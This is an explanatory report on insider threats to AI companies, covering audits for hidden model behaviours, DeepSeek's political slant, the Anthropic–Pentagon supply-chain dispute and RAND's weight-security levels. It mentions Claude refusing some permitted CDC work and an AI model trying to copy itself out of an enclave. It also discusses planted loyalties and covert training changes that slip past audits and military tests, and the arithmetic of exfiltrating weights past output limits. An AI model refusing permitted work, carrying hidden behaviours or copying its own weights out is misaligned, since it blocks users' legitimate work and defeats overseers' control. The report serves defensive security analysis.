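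**Independent audits** examine the finished model, so they could in principle catch a hidden behaviour however it got there, including through a poisoned web page. The results above suggest that they will miss many. Independence matters mainly because an insider knows the company's own tests but not an outside auditor's unpublished questions. This only helps if the company gives the auditor enough access. Someone also has to check that users get the same model the auditor examined, for instance by comparing hashes.

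Forethought recommends combining audits with tamper-proof records of all training data and protection against swaps. In a self-described rough note, the author suspects that leading AI companies currently rely on audits alone. Companies have published little that would confirm or refute this.

### Political tests of Chinese models

Some of the same questions arise about models from China, where the developer, or the government that regulates it, might want to influence the models' answers and could do so without an insider acting in secret.

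A consistent political slant is the easiest kind of manipulation to detect, because an evaluator can ask about sensitive subjects repeatedly and compare the answers with those of other models. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models it tested.

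That difference has been measured, and in this case there is also good reason to infer that it is intentional. Chinese rules require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude to help reword politically sensitive queries. But because the law openly requires this censorship, it is not a secret loyalty. Evaluators also have to decide what a neutral answer would be, which Banerjee and Aarne acknowledge is politically disputed.

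Differences in code are more worrying and harder to explain. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote code with serious vulnerabilities 19% of the time when the prompt contained no political details. The figure rose to 27% when CrowdStrike told the model that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. A programmer working for a Tibetan organisation would have good reason to avoid the model, whatever the cause.

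CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to do this. It suggested that training the model to follow the party's line might have inadvertently made it worse at tasks it associated with disfavoured groups. The pattern would also be clumsy sabotage, because any hacker who found the vulnerabilities, including one hostile to China, could exploit them.

An American case also shows the risk of inferring intent from a model's behaviour. In July 2025, users discovered that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model knew that xAI had made it.

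The name-swapping test that Lamerton and Roger used would help here too. An evaluator could keep the coding task the same and replace Tibet with other remote regions, then with other places that Beijing regards as sensitive. If the code were worse only for the sensitive places, politics would be a much more likely cause than unfamiliarity. To show that someone had planned it, an investigator would still need evidence from inside the company, such as the training data or instructions to the staff who prepared it. DeepSeek has published R1's weights but not its training data.

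## Anthropic and the Pentagon: foreign staff and control over a deployed model

Anyone who uses a Chinese model has to consider what its developer, or the government behind it, wanted the model to do. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, raised a similar worry about an American supplier when its secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Congress created this label for suppliers whose products someone might use to sabotage government systems.

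Two of the department's security arguments concerned insiders. One was that Anthropic employs Chinese citizens, whom China's government could order to help it. The other was that Anthropic could change Claude against the military's wishes. A California court ruled against the designation in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld it under a different law in September.

### The dispute in brief

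The Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work, since March 2025. The terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

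On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security, while the second implied that it was essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation on X.

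The formal decision followed on 3 March and relied on two procurement laws. Challenges under these laws go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. District Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended the government's actions on 26 March. On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the designation under the other law.

### China's National Intelligence Law

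Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, stated in a court declaration on 17 March that Anthropic employs many foreign nationals, including Chinese citizens. He said this adds to the risk because China's National Intelligence Law could oblige those citizens to help its intelligence services.

Article 7 of that law, which China passed in 2017, requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law", and to keep secret what they know about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask citizens for this help, and Article 10 lets them work abroad. Under Article 28, someone who obstructs them can face up to 15 days' detention or a criminal charge. The law makes no exception for citizens living abroad, but it doesn't specify how far the duty goes, for instance whether a citizen must steal from an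 employer on request.

A Chinese engineer in San Francisco therefore has a legal duty that an American colleague doesn't have, but China would find it hard to punish someone in California for ignoring it. It would more likely apply pressure through the engineer's parents in China or the renewal of the engineer's passport, and it could do so without a statute.

People the law doesn't cover can also be pressured through their relatives. Chinese nationals who settle abroad and become citizens of another country lose their Chinese citizenship, so a naturalised American with a mother in Shanghai has no duty under Article 7 but may be just as easy to threaten.

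### The evidence about Anthropic's staff

Michael's argument was about what Chinese employees might do. Nobody has publicly identified an Anthropic employee who acted for China. Michael made the argument only after he had written the department's only risk analysis, a four-page memo dated 2 March. The reasons Lin quotes from the memo are about contract terms, Anthropic's conduct in the negotiations and its statements to the press. None concerns the nationality of Anthropic's staff.

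Anthropic's head of public sector, Thiyagu Ramasamy, replied in a declaration that the company's employees had gone through government security-clearance vetting and that cleared staff had built the models meant for classified networks. The government's counterintelligence and security agency also granted Anthropic itself a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and reviews of this kind consider foreign ownership and influence. An employee could still be a foreign agent, since a clearance can miss one and many staff who work on Anthropic's general research don't need a clearance. But the vetting gave the department a chance to raise the issue earlier, and Lin found no documented supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the public dispute.

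Anthropic's policy towards China is also evidence against the idea that its leaders are soft on Beijing. In September 2025 it barred majority Chinese-owned companies, including their overseas operations, from its services, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). However, restricting customers does nothing to stop an employee recruited as a foreign agent.

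Other leading AI companies also employ researchers from China, but the Pentagon didn't designate those companies. The government said it treated Anthropic differently because it didn't trust the company. At a hearing in May, the government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile posture" and the prospect of new restrictions, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*. Lin concluded that, by August, trust was the only factor unique to Anthropic that the government still relied on.

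If trust in a company's leaders is what separates Anthropic from its rivals, the nationality of its staff adds very little to the case. A foreign intelligence service can recruit an engineer just as easily at a company whose leaders agree with the Pentagon as at one whose leaders don't. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the time Anthropic lost favour. Seven months later, the FBI arrested Alfozan for allegedly bugging a room where OpenAI's leaders briefed government officials.

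### Hiring by nationality

American law limits what a company could do about this risk. Employers generally can't reject US citizens, refugees, people with asylum or most people who recently got green cards because of their citizenship status. They have more freedom to turn down someone on a temporary visa, but a rule against Chinese applicants could be illegal discrimination by national origin. There are exceptions for jobs that need a security clearance and jobs where a law or government contract requires citizenship.

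Under US export controls, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, and the employer may need a licence. A company can therefore be legally required to keep some employees away from certain files, but also forbidden to reject applicants because of where they come from. In 2023, the Justice Department sued SpaceX for turning away refugees and people with asylum, a practice for which SpaceX had cited export rules. The department dropped the case in 2025.

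American AI research also depends heavily on people from China. The think tank MacroPolo estimated that in 2022, 38% of top-tier AI researchers at US institutions had earned their first degree in China, compared with 37% in the United States. First degrees are only a rough guide to nationality, and many of these researchers have since become Americans. But a company that excluded all of these researchers would lose much of its talent, and some would take their skills back to China.

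Nor would excluding them remove most of the risk. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, of whom 300 are Chinese citizens. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 of the Chinese citizens is a foreign agent, ten times the rate among everyone else. These numbers are invented, since nobody knows the real ones. The expected number of agents is

300 ÷ 1,000 + 4,700 ÷ 10,000 = 0.30 + 0.47 = 0.77

Dismissing all 300 Chinese citizens would still leave 61% of the expected agents in place, and each person dismissed would have a 99.9% chance of being innocent. The company would do better to limit what each employee can access, which protects against agents of any country.

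Like Abouammo, Korbein Schultz is an American who worked for another country. He was a US Army intelligence analyst from Texas and received a seven-year sentence in 2025 for selling military documents to a contact in China. Ding's case fits the Pentagon's concern better, but ambition is enough to explain what he did, whether or not China's National Intelligence Law played a part.

### Who can change Claude on a classified network

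The argument about control began in March, when the Pentagon's lawyers wrote that Anthropic could disable or alter its model "either before or during ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt that someone was crossing its red lines (Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*). In his declaration of 17 March, Michael likewise said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

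Anthropic answered with declarations from Ramasamy and its chief science officer. The table compares their account with the government's position, as Lin's order describes them.

| Question | Anthropic's evidence | The government's position |
|---|---|---|
| Can Anthropic switch off or alter a model already in use? | No. The model is static, and Anthropic has no access to it | Claimed on 17 March that it could, but offered no evidence and later dropped the point |
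| Can Anthropic read the military's queries? | No | Offered no evidence that it could |
| Can Anthropic change the next version? | Yes, but the military and its cloud providers test each version first | A hidden change could get past the tests because AI models are opaque |
| Who decides when a new version goes live? | The military | Did not dispute this |

Claude Gov also has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. The ban on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance was only a contract term. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see whether the military was complying.

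This arrangement protects the military from many of the insiders described earlier. An Anthropic employee working for China couldn't look up an officer's queries, the way Alzabarah allegedly looked up Twitter users, or edit the instructions of a running model, the way someone at xAI did. But the employee could still steal a copy of the weights from Anthropic, or tamper with the next version before delivery.

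The government soon shifted its argument to future versions of the model. In a second declaration, on 24 March, Michael discussed only the risk in model updates. Government lawyers later told Lin that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They said Anthropic might secretly alter a future model in advance to reflect its own moral and policy judgments. Lin took this change as one sign that the original reasons were a pretext.

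The later argument is still the better one, because Anthropic decides how to train each version and training can make a model refuse a task. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. The CDC was using the commercial version, which has more restrictions than Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. There is no sign of malice in the record, but the episode shows that a developer's choices can stop a government user from getting work done.

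In another, more ambiguous example from the department, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to media reports that Anthropic put in the court record, the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the contractor was Palantir (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026)). Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Amodei told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to Claude's use in the operation, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

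Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told the department it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a red line. The call would have been about whether a use broke the contract, and a refusal wouldn't have switched anything off. The military understandably disliked the idea of asking a supplier for permission during an operation.

### Whether the military's tests would find a hidden change

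Before the military approves a version of Claude, the military and its cloud providers give the model prompts that mimic real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and earlier models. Lin noted that the government produced no evidence that these tests would miss a vulnerability Anthropic had introduced.

The government could have drawn on published research in which Lamerton and Roger's auditors never uncovered a loyalty planted in a model without knowing the name of the politician it favoured. A tester who doesn't know which country, weapon or unit would trigger a change in Claude's behaviour might do no better. The department's tests have the advantage of using the kinds of tasks the military plans to give the model, but they can't cover every circumstance of a future war.

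This concern applies to every supplier. In Lin's court, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier to national security than any other "black box" model. The concern also extends beyond a company's leaders, because a single employee on the training team might be able to plant a hidden behaviour regardless of the chief executive's view of the Pentagon.

The two security arguments are more serious together than separately. A foreign agent at an AI company couldn't reach Claude on a classified network, but could try to influence the version that replaces it. Removing Anthropic wouldn't solve this, because the military would then depend on another company's training team. It would do more good to require whichever company supplies the model to record who changes the training data and have a second person approve each change.

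### Two laws, two rulings

Both courts had to decide what "supply-chain risk" means, but under laws with different wording.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Year Congress passed it | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb in the definition | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Does the definition cover Anthropic? | No (Lin) | Yes (D.C. Circuit, 2–1) |
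| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government |

Lin read section 3252 as a law about "covert acts or hacks", not positions a supplier takes openly on contract terms. She cited the Pentagon's 2012 instructions, which described the danger as sabotage or subversion by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or other hostile groups. She reasoned that a supplier doesn't become an adversary by asking probing questions or insisting on its terms.

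Lin also found that Hegseth had skipped required steps. He did not meaningfully discuss less drastic measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael instead of the department's intelligence under secretary. Most seriously, she found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. She cited Hegseth's complaint about the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and an email Michael sent the day after the designation, telling Anthropic the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier in the usual way.

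A month later, the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under section 4713. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave the key words their dictionary meanings. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critique from a technology trade association, to "manipulate" can mean simply to control something skilfully, and to "deny" can mean to decline to allow something. On this reading, a company that trains its model not to do something the military wants is manipulating the model to deny a function. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

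The majority replied to the point that Anthropic has no kill switch by saying that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny. Katsas had made a similar point at the hearing in May, saying that AI would be totally different three months later. The judges also noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

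On this reasoning, the power to withhold a useful new version is itself a security risk. It may well be one for a military that has built its work around a single model. But the majority's reading could cover almost any software supplier that controls its own updates and limits how customers may use its software.

The majority rejected Anthropic's other arguments too. It held that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every possible use of Claude by every contractor. It treated the lack of advance notice as harmless, because Anthropic received the department's reasons on 19 March and Hegseth turned down its request to reconsider on 3 June. On free speech, it found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company supported AI regulation.

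Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words beside it in the law, which include "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". She therefore read it as covering "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", which would exclude a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

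The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in section 3252, so the rulings are compatible on that point. They are much harder to reconcile on motive, because Lin saw direct evidence that officials were punishing speech, while the D.C. Circuit saw a disagreement over a contract.

### Open restrictions and covert sabotage

Suppose an officer asks Claude to choose targets for a drone that will strike without human approval.

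If the contract forbids this but Anthropic hasn't trained Claude to refuse, Claude may well do it, and Anthropic won't know unless someone tells it. If Anthropic has trained Claude to refuse and has disclosed that, the officer gets no targets. But the department would have known about the refusal before approving that version, and could have kept the previous one or bought a different model. If Anthropic or one of its employees has secretly trained Claude to choose the wrong targets, the officer gets a plausible list and may act on it.

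The openly stated restrictions create a risk of dependence, because the military may need something its supplier won't provide. The military can reduce this risk by reading the contract, testing for refusals and keeping a second supplier. Covert sabotage is more dangerous because the military doesn't know it is happening. A second supplier helps against sabotage only if someone compares the two models' answers and notices which one is wrong.

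Katsas is right that good intentions don't necessarily make a change safe. If Anthropic added a refusal without telling the military and an officer discovered it during an operation, the company's good intentions wouldn't help the officer. This is a good reason to make suppliers disclose every restriction they build in, but it does little to justify treating a disclosed restriction as sabotage.

The government's best reply is that a company that openly objects to autonomous weapons might also interfere with them secretly, because its strong feelings give it a motive. Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would do this. If anything, its behaviour suggests the opposite. A company planning to sabotage the military would be better off quietly accepting the new terms and staying on the classified network. Anthropic instead argued publicly for its restrictions and repeatedly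 offered to help the department move to another supplier.

A foreign agent would also have good reason to avoid a public quarrel that might get the company's model removed. Disagreement over a contract is therefore a poor way to find either kind of saboteur.

Some of the Pentagon's supporters make a narrower case that doesn't depend on sabotage. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), says Lin gave too little weight to the operational uncertainty when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". That is a reasonable ground for not buying from Anthropic, but the designation also bars other contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

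### The rehearing request

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also complained that an American company had received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)).

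The request was still pending in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's case history, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Until a court overturns the September ruling, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work.

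## RAND's security levels: what protecting model weights would take

The military may be able to detect tampering by testing a new version of Claude, but testing can't stop an insider at Anthropic from copying the weights for a foreign government. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) examined how a company could prevent such theft and introduced the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, that specialists now use to describe how well an AI company protects its models.

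Each level corresponds to a class of attacker. A company at SL3 can probably stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees, while one at SL5 could plausibly stop most of the highest-priority operations by the most capable states. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5 and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

### How RAND set the levels

The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from AI companies, and listed 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could get closer to a model's weights. They sorted these into nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access control system, bypassing it, attacks specific to AI, eavesdropping and other unusual routes to data, physical access, supply chain attacks, and human intelligence. They generally included a vector only if they could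 find a real attack that had used it. For some AI-specific vectors and some secret state methods, they relied on what the experts told them.

The human intelligence category covers bribing or persuading an employee, extortion, planting a job candidate, gaining leverage over the company as an investor or partner, and getting access with the approval of the company's leaders. An employee's loyalty is weaker protection than it seems. RAND points out that recruiters don't need to admit whom they work for. An engineer who would never help a foreign government might help someone posing as a campaigner for more openness about AI. A recruiter can also ask for a small favour, such as copying one file, and later threaten to report the engineer for it.

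*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up report, uses the same classes of attacker. The table gives the rough size of operation that defines each class.

| Class of attacker | People | Time | Budget | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amateurs | 1 | Days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| Opportunistic professionals | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
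| Crime syndicates and insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million | SL3 |
| Leading states, standard operations | 100 | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| Leading states, top-priority operations | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

An insider usually has far less money than a crime syndicate but starts with access. A foreign agent doesn't fit neatly into this scheme. An engineer who steals weights out of resentment belongs in the third class, but if an intelligence service recruits the same engineer, the company faces someone with an insider's access and a state's resources. Measures that stop an engineer acting alone may not stop one with a state's help.

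The experts estimated each class of attacker's chance of succeeding with each vector, on a scale from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). They assumed the target was an average technology company with only basic security. If a vector scored 1 for criminal groups but 3 for a standard state operation, RAND would generally put the countermeasures to it at SL4. Eight of the 38 vectors were probably feasible only for states.

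These scores are informed guesses. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, and RAND combined their opinions into a rough consensus rather than averaging them. The experts agreed fairly well about amateurs and criminals but much less about states, whose best operations often stay secret. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

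### Measures against insiders

SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. Specific measures against insiders begin at SL3, and each higher level adds more.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to weights | Through software that makes copying hard | Through specialised hardware | On an isolated network or inside sealed devices |
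| Control over colleagues | Two people approve sensitive code | Changes also wait at least 24 hours | Nobody works with the system alone |
| Personnel | Screening every six months for staff with access | Stricter reliability checks and some integrity tests | Bodyguards and counterintelligence support |
| Suggested outbound limit | 1% of the weights a year, on some interfaces | 5% a year, across all connections | 50 GB a month, by any route |
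| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

At SL3, even researchers who work with the weights every day can't read them directly. One option is to give researchers a few reviewed functions, such as one that runs the model on a piece of text. The security team has to choose these functions carefully. If one returns a single weight, a program could call it billions of times and rebuild the whole file. Alternatively, researchers can run any code they like on a server that limits how much data comes out, or work freely in an isolated room where nobody may carry electronic devices in or out.

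RAND suggests that at most 100 people have output-limited access, 50 have access in an isolated room, and 20 be able to copy the weights. Some experts said the weights couldn't be secure unless a company cut access to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

Employees also learn how to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. This supports making reporting easy, but the figure leaves out innocent employees who also worried their colleagues.

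At SL4, RAND's most important protections no longer rely on software alone. For example, monitoring logs pass through one-way hardware to a separate network, so an administrator can't edit them afterward. A 24-hour wait on changes to the code that controls access to the weights gives colleagues time to object. Without it, an attacker who had taken over two employees' computers could propose a change from one and approve it from the other overnight. Staff also get instructions for reporting suspected illegitimate access to someone outside the company, such as the FBI, in case a senior executive is involved.

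Under SL5, nobody can recover a lost key that protects the weights, so an attacker cannot get one by tricking a help desk. SL5 also requires guards for executives and people who handle sensitive material, because a state might threaten them.

### Limits on outbound data

Model weights are unusually large files, and those of leading models already took up terabytes in 2024. Hardware that lets data leave the building only slowly can therefore delay a theft, even if the thief has full access and nobody notices.

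The time needed is the size of the file divided by the transfer rate. For a file of one terabyte (10¹² bytes) and a connection that carries 10 megabytes a second, that is

10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds ≈ 28 hours

At 100 kilobytes a second, it is

10¹² ÷ 10⁵ = 10,000,000 seconds ≈ 116 days

This assumes that the thief needs the whole file at full size, uses the entire connection without a break and has no other way to get data out. In practice, a smaller copy may suffice. If the developer stores each weight in 16 bits, a thief can round it to 4, which cuts the file to a quarter of its size, and still get a model that performs decently. Many models also consist of partly separate "experts", and RAND warns that stealing some of them might be enough to obtain dangerous abilities. It recommends assuming that the useful part of the weights is at most a tenth of their full size.

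| What the thief takes | At 10 MB a second | At 100 KB a second | At 5% of the full file a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full file (1 TB) | 28 hours | 116 days | 20 years |
| 4-bit copy (250 GB) | 7 hours | 29 days | 5 years |
| A tenth (100 GB) | 3 hours | 12 days | 2 years |

The limit has to apply to all connections together. If ten cables each carry 100 kilobytes a second, a thief can copy out the full file in 12 days instead of 116. The limit also doesn't stop a thief from carrying the file out on a hard drive.

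RAND's examples show how easily a company could set a limit too high. For SL3, it suggests keeping total output each year below 1% of the size of the weights, but also mentions giving up to 50 accounts a quota of one gigabyte a month each. For a one-terabyte file, 1% is 10 gigabytes a year, while 50 accounts using their full quotas could output 600 gigabytes. A researcher with one account would need about 21 years to take a 4-bit copy, but someone who controlled all 50 would need only five months. The SL5 limit of 50 gigabytes a month also allows 600 gigabytes a year, although several people have to review and approve each transfer.

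The experts disagreed sharply about whether such limits would interfere with legitimate work. The SL4 limit for a one-terabyte model is about 1.6 kilobytes a second. If a token is four bytes, that is 400 tokens a second, enough to stream answers to eight users at 50 tokens a second each. This might be enough for a small research team, but not for a popular chatbot. A company could run more sites, each with its own copy and limit, but it would then have more copies to guard.

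For public products at SL5, RAND proposes sealed devices that can run and fine-tune a model but have no way to output its weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

### Why insights are harder to protect

A limit on outbound data does almost nothing to protect algorithmic insights. Even at 1.6 kilobytes a second, it would take only about half a minute to send out a 50-kilobyte document describing a new training method, and a researcher could remember the main idea without copying anything.

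Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the 2024 framework to this problem. They consulted 20 experts, ten of whom attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and listed 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories. Six are specific to insights:

- drawing secrets out of someone in conversation
- learning them from a former employee
- watching or listening from outside the building
- watching or listening from inside it
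- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoning a model's training data so that it later reveals secrets

Weights can stay on a few guarded servers, but researchers have to share insights with each other to put them to use, often in documents like those Linwei Ding copied from Google. Competitors can also infer some insights from a model's answers or speed. The most valuable insights are not necessarily the hardest to steal. The idea behind the transformer, the design underlying modern language models, is short enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

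About every eight months from 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. At that rate, a rival who stole a year's worth of improvements could train an equally good model with roughly a third of the chips. The rival would still need chips, data and skilled engineers.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose compartments as the main defence, with stricter rules as their five levels rise. At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it. At level 3, the company gives projects codewords, monitors what passes between them, and restricts copying, pasting and screenshots. At level 4, it encrypts each compartment separately and makes employees take holidays, since a cover-up may fail while the person maintaining it is away. It may also give people slightly different versions of a document so that it can trace a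 leaked copy to its source.

At level 5, nobody can belong to two of the most sensitive compartments or work remotely on protected insights, and researchers may have to live on site. A company can choose different levels for its weights and insights, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for insights.

Compartments are a particular burden in AI research because researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different projects. AI tools can also undermine compartments. A coding assistant with access to the whole codebase might expose details of a project to an engineer who isn't allowed to see it, so a company has to restrict the assistant's access as well as the engineer's.

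The experts largely agreed that compartments and personnel security are important but disagreed about physical measures. Those from intelligence backgrounds mostly thought soundproofing and shielded rooms were essential for defending against states, while some cybersecurity specialists doubted they were worth the money. The groups may have disagreed because each was thinking of the attacks it knows best.

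### The SL5 Standard

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues turn RAND's top level, SL5, into a more detailed plan in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). They work with the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025. The task force wants AI companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to reach SL5 within six months of deciding to. The March 2026 draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as secure buildings and new chip features.

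The plan is mainly meant for a company close to automating AI research. Such a company would get much of a model's value from using it internally, so the protected network has no internet connection and no public services. The company wouldn't have to serve millions of customers through a very narrow connection, but customers couldn't use the protected model directly.

The weights sit in "weight enclaves", isolated sections of this network that each occupy a single building. Nobody can write and run code interactively inside an enclave. A researcher studying the model's internal activity has to write a program, get it tested and signed, and send it in. Hardware limits how much data comes out, but Thiergart and colleagues have not yet set a figure. They suggest saving capacity by summarising results inside the enclave or removing the model's reasoning from its answers. The same limit would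 slow down an AI model that tried to copy itself out, which they count as another kind of insider threat.

The plan sorts staff into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a background questionnaire modelled on the US government's security clearance form, and the company rechecks them every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 at the highest. Staff at level 3 and above must report foreign contacts, and from level 4 they must also report travel. Only people at level 5 may enter the secure areas without an escort, and at least two must be present at all times. Two people, at least one of them at level 5, must approve any operation on the weights.

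Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that a private company can't search government records the way a clearance investigator can, and they doubt that private vetting is enough against a leading state. They haven't settled how to screen people who aren't US citizens, or how much monitoring is feasible in US states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

They also let a company's own chief security officer certify its secure buildings, but question whether this provides meaningful assurance. It probably provides less than an outside inspection would, because the officer works for the company that has to pay for any repairs.

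### Where companies stand

Anthropic sets its own security requirements in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which uses a different scale from RAND's, so its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is not the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company first applied ASL-3 to a released model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. The standard covers both misuse of the model and theft of its weights, and Anthropic designed the security measures mainly to stop non-state attackers.

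On 14 May 2025, the same month as that release, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders the standard covers. The standard had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new wording excludes both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but it makes a considerable difference because it also excludes sophisticated insiders who are not state-compromised and state-compromised insiders who are not highly sophisticated.

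| Type of insider | Before 14 May 2025 | From 14 May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsophisticated, acting alone | Not excluded | Not excluded |
| Unsophisticated, working for a state | Not excluded | Excluded |
| Sophisticated, acting alone | Not excluded | Excluded |
| Highly sophisticated, working for a state | Excluded | Excluded |

The earlier wording of the ASL-3 standard still covered a junior engineer whom a foreign service had bribed or threatened. The new wording did not, so a foreign agent could fall outside the standard however unskilled they were. Anthropic may still have had measures that would catch such a person, since the exclusion only meant that the company didn't promise to meet the standard against them. But RAND's SL3 covers insiders, including a senior member of the research team, so a company could meet ASL-3 under the new wording without reaching SL3.

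Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, provides for regular risk reports, outside review and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company says it had always expected some of the later safeguards, such as preventing state-level actors from misusing its models, to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone. It had hoped to coordinate with governments by the time it needed them.

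Outside estimates are consistent with this picture. The security assessments that Mehta reported in 2026 put both Anthropic and OpenAI below SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that most leading developers might already be taking the measures at the two lowest levels of their own scale, but that scale covers the protection of insights, and they don't name companies. RAND didn't design its levels as a compliance test, and two assessors could reasonably reach different answers about the same company.

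OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, and Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, have taken part in planning for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues thank both for their contributions, but add that the people they thank don't necessarily endorse the document. Stuckey and Clinton's participation also doesn't commit either company to building anything.

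### Whether SL5 is worth the cost

The case for SL5 begins with how much a thief would gain from stealing a model's weights. RAND cites estimates that training cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but that someone with the weights can generate a thousand tokens for less than half a cent. A company can't take stolen weights back. If future models can do most AI research themselves, a state would have an even stronger reason to steal one, and the developer could lose its lead over every rival.

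The most obvious objection is expense. RAND expects a security team of about 100 people at SL4, and SL5 adds armed guards, secure buildings and custom hardware. A company that pays for this while its competitors don't could fall behind them, which would also be bad for security if the company that took the lead protected its models less well.

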